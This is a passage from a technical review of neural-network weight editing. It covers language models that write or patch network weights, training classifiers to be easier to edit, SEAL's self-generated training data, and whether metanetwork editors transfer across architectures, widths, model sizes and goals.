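Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write complete networks without tools. Goworek and colleagues repeated this for the game Breakout, using networks with 20,486 weights. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment. Most of the weights in such a network are zero. The rest turn neurons fully on or off to calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there.

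Astra had in effect written a program and converted it into weights. Two language models independently translated one of the networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

This works less well when no simple program exists. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for ordinary training. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested 20 unpublished games and found that the best of the written networks solved 56% of new levels, while Python programs by the four strongest language models solved 97% to 100%. Small random changes to the networks' weights removed most of their success. Letter counting also follows an exact rule, which may be why Gemini's edits did so well on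 that task.

### Training a network to be easier to edit

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* prepares the network being edited rather than the language model that edits it. Five language models were asked to correct image classifiers, for example by moving a bird species to another class. Each request specified five or eight images whose predictions should change and 64 whose predictions should stay the same. The language models never received the images and could only check how the network responded to them, with at most 20 checks and eight edits.

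In a pilot study, Opus mostly edited the classifier's last layer, and usually changed only the weights for the old and new classes. The new method, Edit-Ready Training, makes practice edits of this kind while the classifier trains. It finds a direction d that separates the images to be moved from the others, then adds βd to the new class's weights and subtracts βd from the old class's. For an image with features f, this shifts the new class's score relative to the old class's by 2β(d · f).

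Suppose the old class leads by 3 points on average and d · f is 2. The method chooses β so that the new class will lead by 1 point:

β = (3 + 1) / (2 × 2) = 1

The training loss then measures whether predictions for other images of the same species also change and whether unrelated predictions stay the same. It resembles MEND's loss, but here training uses the error to adjust the target network. Anton Sinitsin's early method also prepared the target network for editing, but its edits were made by gradient descent.

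Preparation helped most where ordinary classifiers were hard to edit. On one task, which was to correct a confusion between two classes, it raised Astra's average score from 0.46 to 0.79 and Opus's from 0.44 to 0.74. In four of the nine test settings, ordinary classifiers were already easy to edit and preparation added little. Preparation has to happen during training, so it doesn't help with a finished model unless someone trains it further.

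### Can language models patch other language models yet?

The answer depends on what counts as a patch. Skianis and Likas report that Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude in *WeightBench* that agents can't yet patch language models. Skianis and Likas's own editors succeeded, but on short tasks that the target model could already do with examples in its prompt.

von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, test ten kinds of edit, mostly on Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion weights. The possible requests include changing word associations, enforcing an output format and updating facts. A separate program applies each proposed edit to a clean copy of the target and compares it with the original. Teaching the target aliases and recoding were the easiest tasks.

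Limits on running the target model are hard to compare between studies because they count passes differently. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also allows 50 passes, but one pass can generate up to 512 complete answers. Under Skianis and Likas's rules, generating 512 answers of 1,000 tokens each would use 8,000 passes.

A language model can also write an editing program that others can reuse. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that rerunning such a program on independently trained networks produced effective edits, whereas copying the original weight changes to those networks did not. The program calculates a new edit from each network's own weights, so it doesn't rely on the networks having their neurons in the same order.

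### SEAL learns to propose its own training data

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, is a 2025 system from other researchers at MIT. It trains a language model to improve itself, but the model proposes text instead of weight changes. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which can contain restated facts, conclusions and settings such as the learning rate. A program fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on this text and tests the updated model on questions without the passage.
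2. In the outer loop, the program keeps the self-edits that improved the answers and trains the model to write more like them. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 33% of questions correctly before learning from the passages. Fine-tuning directly on the passages barely helped, so SEAL trained the model on conclusions it drew from them. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that SEAL had a success rate of 72.5% and did better than prompting with examples or self-edits without reinforcement learning.

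SEAL's outer loop gives it practice at proposing changes and feedback on the results, which Astra and the other general-purpose editors lack. But each trial needs a fine-tuning run, and gradient descent still determines how the weights change. SEAL can therefore teach the model new information without anyone working out where to store it, although a hand-written neuron is easier to inspect and remove.

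Neither approach handles a series of changes well. Repeated self-edits made SEAL worse at earlier tasks, according to El Español. Skianis and Likas found that two separately written edits rarely worked together in one model, although an editor that wrote edits for both tasks at once matched fine-tuning on both.

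## Do editors carry over to other architectures, sizes and goals?

GPT-6 Astra can work on almost any network it can load because it writes new code for each one, but it took about 20 hours to stop one small model from looping. Trained editors usually return a result within seconds, but they have learned from particular networks and requests. A user may instead bring different weights in the same architecture, another architecture, a much larger model or a new goal.

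Most direct tests of such transfer use meta-models that predict a property of a network, such as its accuracy. Editing is probably harder, because an edit has to get many weights right at once. A meta-model that can't predict an unfamiliar network's accuracy is unlikely to edit that network well, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good edit.

### Other weights in the same architecture

MEND and Text-to-LoRA learn what particular directions in one model's internal state do. Fine-tuning doesn't rearrange a model's neurons, so an editor may still work on a lightly fine-tuned copy, but a long series of edits can change the model enough to make the editor fail. In a network trained from different random starting weights, the neuron in the same position does an unrelated job, which is why copying weight changes between independently trained networks failed in *WeightCode*.

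Equivariant metanetworks avoid the problem of neuron order, and they carry over to new weights if the training was similar. The metanetwork that repaired pruned ResNet-18 classifiers is an example. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested it on networks from 240 training runs that were not used to train it, each with different random starting weights, learning rate and weight decay. But all the networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same images.

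Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested whether metanetworks that predict accuracy carry over to vision transformers fine-tuned from a different pretrained model, or backbone. They trained the metanetworks on networks fine-tuned from four backbones, then tested them on every network fine-tuned from a fifth. All 3,640 networks have the same architecture, with about 22 million weights.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the predictions order correctly minus the share they order incorrectly. Guessing gives a correlation of 0.

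| Method | Familiar backbones, all networks together | Familiar backbones, average within each | Unseen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer | 0.855 | 0.600 | 0.003 |
| Message passing on the full graph | 0.821 | 0.627 | 0.109 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork | 0.885 | 0.802 | 0.203 |

On the unseen backbone, the best method ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% before. Every method predicted the actual accuracies less well than always guessing the average would have.

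The middle column helps explain the failure. Some backbones lead to more accurate networks than others, so a meta-model can score well by identifying which backbone a network came from. This is especially true of the simple statistics, whose score falls from 0.855 to 0.600 when networks are compared only with others from the same backbone. The hierarchical metanetwork learned more than how to identify backbones, but most of what it learned didn't apply to weights from another pretraining run.

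A matching architecture is therefore not enough for an editor to work. A company that trains an editor on its own classifiers can reasonably expect it to work on the next classifier from the same training process, but has much less reason to expect it to work on a downloaded model with the same architecture.

### Another architecture

Editors with a fixed input size can't accept most other architectures. MEND's editor for a 4096 × 4096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers as input, but an 896 × 896 matrix supplies only 1,792. Padding the input with zeros would let the editor run, but it would still apply rules it learned for a different model's directions.

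A graph metanetwork has no fixed input size, because it applies the same small networks to every node and edge. It can process graphs with twice as many layers or neurons as those it was trained on, but this doesn't guarantee that its output will be good.

One reason an editor may work poorly on a new architecture is the labels in its input graph. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues label each edge with its type, such as an ordinary linear layer or the link between queries and values in an attention head. A metanetwork trained only on transformers has not learned to process convolutional edges. Extra layers can cause the same problem if each layer has its own learned label.

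Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested transfer between more closely related architectures. They started with eight public versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and cut smaller networks out of them. Each smaller network keeps 6 to 12 of the original blocks and, within each block, the channels, attention heads and MLP neurons with the largest weights. They then fine-tuned these smaller networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

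The metanetworks trained on 53 architectures with up to 48 million weights and were tested on six others with between 2.4 and 33.5 million. In predicting accuracy, the best hierarchical metanetwork ordered about 93% of pairs of networks correctly (a rank correlation of 0.863), compared with 90% for simple statistics (0.795) and 79% for message passing on the full graph (0.577).

Part of the gap between the two metanetworks comes from memory limits. The full-graph version had to store shorter lists of numbers to fit on the GPU. The hierarchical version saved memory in its first layer, which updates each weight using the averages of its row, column and whole matrix instead of computing a separate message for every edge.

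The result shows that a metanetwork can handle new combinations of depth and width. However, the test networks came from the same eight parents as the training networks, so the metanetwork had already learned from other pieces of the same pretrained weights. In the backbone test, performance collapsed when the pretraining changed, even though the architecture stayed the same. A test that changed both architecture and pretraining would be closer to what a user of downloaded models needs, and would probably give much worse results.

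The evidence for editing comes only from small networks. The metanetworks that reduced bias or removed input features handled networks of varying depth and design, but they had been trained on these variations. The results therefore show that one editor can handle a varied set of networks, but not that it can handle designs outside its training.

### The same function at a different width

Width causes a subtler problem. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that networks of different widths can compute exactly the same function.

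Take the toy network f(x) = 2·relu(x) + relu(x − 1) and copy each hidden unit, halving its outgoing weight. Written as incoming weight, offset and outgoing weight, the units are now:

- two copies of unit A: 1, 0, 1
- two copies of unit B: 1, −1, 0.5

The two copies of A together add 2·relu(x), as the original did, and the copies of B add relu(x − 1). The network still computes the same function, so an editor should change that function in the same way as it would for the original network.

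The made-up editing rule from the section on metanetworks fails this test. It lowers a unit's outgoing weight by a tenth of the sum of the unit's offset and weights. In the original network, it lowered A's outgoing weight from 2 to 1.7. In the wider network, each copy of A has a sum of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so its outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0.8. Together the copies contribute 1.6·relu(x) instead of 1.7·relu(x). The rule handles reordered neurons correctly, but it edits the same function differently when the network is wider.

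Ma and colleagues make three changes to ordinary graph metanetworks:

1. They multiply each weight by the number of inputs to its layer before the metanetwork reads it.
2. Each node takes the average of its incoming messages instead of their sum, which would grow with the number of neurons.
3. To predict a property of the whole network, the metanetwork averages over the neurons in each hidden layer separately.

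The first change alone repairs the toy rule. A's outgoing weight becomes 2 × 2 = 4 in the original network and 4 × 1 = 4 in each copy, so the sum is 5 in both cases. The rule now lowers 4 by 0.5 to 3.5. Converting back gives 3.5/2 = 1.75 in the original and 3.5/4 = 0.875 in each copy, so the copies' weights also add up to 1.75.

These changes don't limit what the metanetwork can learn at a single width, but they cover only copies that share the outgoing weight equally. The network would still compute the same function if the copies of A had outgoing weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and those of B had 1 and 0. A metanetwork that averages the squares of the rescaled outgoing weights would compute (16 + 16 + 4 + 4)/4 = 10 for equal copies, the same as for the original network, but (36 + 4 + 16 + 0)/4 = 14 for these unequal ones.

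Another weakness is that many weights can be large after rescaling and still have almost no joint effect. Suppose a layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, and every weight is 1/1,024 or −1/1,024. With a suitable pattern of signs, the weights mostly cancel, and the layer shrinks every input to 1/32 of its length. Rescaling turns every weight into 1 or −1, so a metanetwork that processes each weight separately may treat this layer as very different from one that outputs zero, although the two layers do nearly the same thing.

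The remedy for both problems is to let each weight act only by multiplying a neuron's numbers, as it does in the target network. If h_A and h_B are the numbers that describe units A and B, the output node of the original toy network receives (4h_A + 2h_B)/2 = 2h_A + h_B. With the unequal copies, it receives (6h_A + 2h_A + 4h_B + 0)/4, which is also 2h_A + h_B. Ma and colleagues call the result a matrix-product metanetwork. The restriction could make the metanetwork less capable at a given width, but they saw no loss in their experiments.

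### How far does the repair reach?

Separately trained networks of different widths are not exact copies of one another, so Ma and colleagues also tested the method on them. In two of the tests, each target network stores one picture by returning the brightness at any given coordinates, and the metanetwork has to identify what the picture shows from the network's weights. For handwritten digits, they trained the metanetwork on 51,000 networks with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and tested it on networks with up to 1,024 per layer. The widest test networks have about 1,500 times as many weights as the training networks.

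In the other two tests, the metanetwork predicts the accuracy of image classifiers. It was trained on 8,000 classifiers with 16 channels per layer (4,970 weights each) and tested on classifiers with up to 512 channels per layer (about 4.7 million weights).

The results depended strongly on how the wide networks had been trained. The best learning rate usually changes with width, and for the digit networks it fell from 0.01 at width 24 to 0.0005 at width 1,024. A set of scaling rules called maximal-update parameterization, or μP, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that training proceeds similarly at every width. Matrix-product metanetworks performed almost equally well at all widths on networks trained with μP. On conventionally trained networks, the repairs still helped, but accuracy declined as width increased, partly because the wider networks already stored their pictures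 less accurately.

On μP-trained classifiers with 512 channels, the three changes mainly corrected the scale of the metanetwork's accuracy predictions. The unmodified metanetwork already ranked these classifiers well, with a rank correlation of 0.761, but its R² was −1.45, far worse than guessing the average. The changes raised R² to 0.71 and left the rank correlation nearly the same, at 0.756. Optimally shifting and rescaling the original predictions would alone have raised R² to 0.68.

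A user who can measure a few wide networks could therefore get much of this benefit from a simple correction. This approach is less promising for an editor, because a prediction is a single number that can be shifted or scaled, whereas an edit may need a different correction for every layer.

Ma and colleagues also prove that, for simple networks of fixed depth, the gap between a matrix-product metanetwork's error at the training width and its error at larger widths shrinks towards zero as the training width grows. The proof requires the wide networks to follow μP and to have the same data, optimiser and distribution of training lengths as the narrow ones, though Ma and colleagues acknowledge that larger models usually train for longer. The narrow networks can be trained conventionally, because μP can match conventional training at one chosen width. Only the large model has to be trained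 differently, which is awkward for someone who wants to edit a model that another organisation has already trained.

The work covers only changes in width. Layers can also be added without changing a network's function, but Ma and colleagues leave open whether equally simple changes could make a metanetwork ignore the added layers. They also didn't test transformers or editing. An editor that met their principle would have to make matching changes to every copy of a neuron, as the repaired toy rule does.

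### Much larger models

Training on small networks and editing large ones would be the most valuable form of transfer, because large networks take a lot of resources to produce and process. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested this kind of transfer for prediction, but not for editing. They trained on networks with at most 48 million weights and tested on vision transformers with 60 to 86 million. Each cell shows the rank correlation, then R².

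| Method | New architectures, familiar sizes | Up to 1.5 times the largest training network | All the larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer | 0.795 / 0.55 | 0.481 / −0.48 | 0.445 / −1.11 |
| Message passing on the full graph | 0.577 / 0.49 | 0.223 / −1.29 | 0.079 / −2.44 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork | 0.849 / 0.94 | 0.324 / 0.50 | 0.207 / 0.05 |

All three methods did much worse on larger networks, even though the largest test network was less than twice the size of the largest network in the training set. Simple statistics were best at ranking the larger networks, while the hierarchical metanetwork's predictions were closest to their actual accuracies.

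The larger networks were also more accurate, averaging 83% compared with 55% for the networks in the training set, and 64% of them were more accurate than every network in the tests at familiar sizes. The metanetwork therefore had to predict unusually high accuracies as well as process unusually large networks, and its estimates for the largest ones were too low. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues present this as a stress test and don't claim that their method can handle much larger networks.

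A metanetwork that Boris Knyazev and colleagues published in 2025 covers a wider range of sizes. It forecasts a network's future weights during training so that training can finish sooner. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the largest network it learned from was a language model with about 1.6 million weights, and the largest it was tried on had about 111 million, roughly 70 times as many. To do this, it had to sample 5% of the edges, and each forecast took more than ten seconds.

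Forecasting a network's future weights is closer to editing than predicting its accuracy is, since the output is new weights. But the forecast only has to continue in a direction that training has already taken, and further training can correct its mistakes. An editor that inserts a skill or reduces bias has no such direction to continue in, and its users usually want to avoid further training.

A much simpler kind of information, the best learning rate, does transfer between sizes. Ma and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study by Greg Yang and colleagues, in which the best learning rate under μP stayed nearly the same for transformers from 128 to 8,192 neurons wide. An engineer can choose the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. This works because μP adjusts the large model's training to suit that learning rate, whereas an editor works on a model that has already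 been trained.

### What would a population of large models cost?

If transfer from small to large networks doesn't work, the alternative is to train the metanetwork on large ones. The vision transformer population provides a yardstick. Its 3,640 networks, at 22 million weights and two bytes per weight, take up about 160 gigabytes. The same number of seven-billion-weight models would take up

3,640 × 7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 51 terabytes

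Producing the networks would be harder than storing them. Those 3,640 networks are saved copies from 728 fine-tuning runs, and someone would have to repeat that many runs with a model more than 300 times as large.

The metanetwork also has to fit each target's graph into memory. The most memory-efficient three-level version from Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used about 13 gigabytes to train on one 22-million-weight transformer. They found that memory use grows in proportion to the target's size, so a seven-billion-weight model would need about 4,300 gigabytes, the memory of 67 GPUs like the one they used. Training an editor takes still more memory, because the program also has to run the edited target and pass the error back through it.

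Populations of LoRA adapters need far less storage and memory than populations of full models. A rank-8 adapter for Mistral-7B has 3.4 million weights, so 3,640 of them would take up about 25 gigabytes. Training a metanetwork on one adapter would take an estimated two gigabytes of memory. This makes it practical to study thousands of fine-tuned versions of a large model.

An adapter, however, records only the changes to one base model, and the same changes would have a different effect on another. A metanetwork trained on Mistral adapters could learn to adjust other Mistral adapters, much as moving weights in one direction gradually made a generated face bald, but it would learn nothing about how to edit Llama. Training on adapters from many base models wouldn't solve this unless the metanetwork also received information about each base model, which brings back the problem of reading a large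 model.

Adapters also leave out some changes that users want, such as removing layers or attention heads, so a metanetwork can't learn from them what a structural edit does. They are a good substitute when every target is a fine-tuned version of one popular model and the goal is to read or adjust the fine-tuning, but not when the editor has to work across base models or change their structure.

### Another goal

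A graph metanetwork can edit many target networks, but it learns only one goal. The editors for regulatory requirements minimise D + λr, where D is the change in outputs, r is the penalty for violating the requirement and λ is the weight on that penalty. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues define the ideal editor for one requirement, one value of λ and one data distribution, and changing any of these changes the correct edit.

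A simple example shows this for λ. Suppose an edit has strength e, from 0 to 1, and that D = e² and r = (1 − e)². The best strength is

e = λ / (1 + λ)

The best edit is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 4. An editor trained with λ = 1 always returns 0.5. For a user who wants λ = 4, that edit has a loss of 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25, compared with 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.8 for the best edit.

The dependence on λ is probably the easiest to remove. The metanetwork could receive λ as an extra input, and the training program could pick a new value in each round. The objective would be the average of D + λr over networks and values of λ. The program already computes both terms, so it needs no new data. The editor would still have to learn a range of edits for each network, so training may take longer or require a larger metanetwork.

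The dependence on data is harder to remove, because the weights alone don't contain all the information an editor needs. Suppose two banks use identical copies of a network but have different customers. The network may treat men and women equally well at one bank and unequally at the other. The banks then need different edits, but an editor that reads only the weights has to give both the same one. It would also need sample records from each bank, or some summary of them, and would lose the advantage of editing without data.

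New tables of data also bring new input features. The label a metanetwork learned for a column of census records has no meaning for a column of marketing records, so a metanetwork trained on one table can't be used on the other without changes, even with the same requirement and the same λ.

Adding a new requirement is harder still. The metanetwork would need a description of the requirement as input, and it would have to train on enough different requirements to learn how descriptions relate to edits. Each training requirement would also need a differentiable score, like those Kalogeropoulos and colleagues designed for their three. Three requirements are far too few to learn a general rule from, whereas Text-to-LoRA, which does take a description as input, used 479 tasks.

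Editors that accept a goal as input can also fail on unfamiliar goals. PropMEND accepts any sentence but did far worse on questions about new entities and relations, and the adapter that named hidden topics failed on headlines.

MEND and Text-to-LoRA accept many goals, but only for one target network. Graph metanetworks can edit many different networks toward a single goal. An editor that accepted many goals and many networks would have to learn how the two interact, since the same request can require different changes in different networks. Pairing each of the 728 fine-tuning runs that produced the vision transformers with as many tasks as Text-to-LoRA used would give nearly 350,000 run-task pairs. Training could use a sample of these, but it would still require running and testing an edited network for every pair sampled.

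Editing procedures are easier to reuse than trained editors. ROME's formula and the programs in *WeightCode* work on different networks because they calculate each edit from the new target. A trained editor saves time by skipping most of that calculation, so it depends heavily on the new target resembling those it was trained on.
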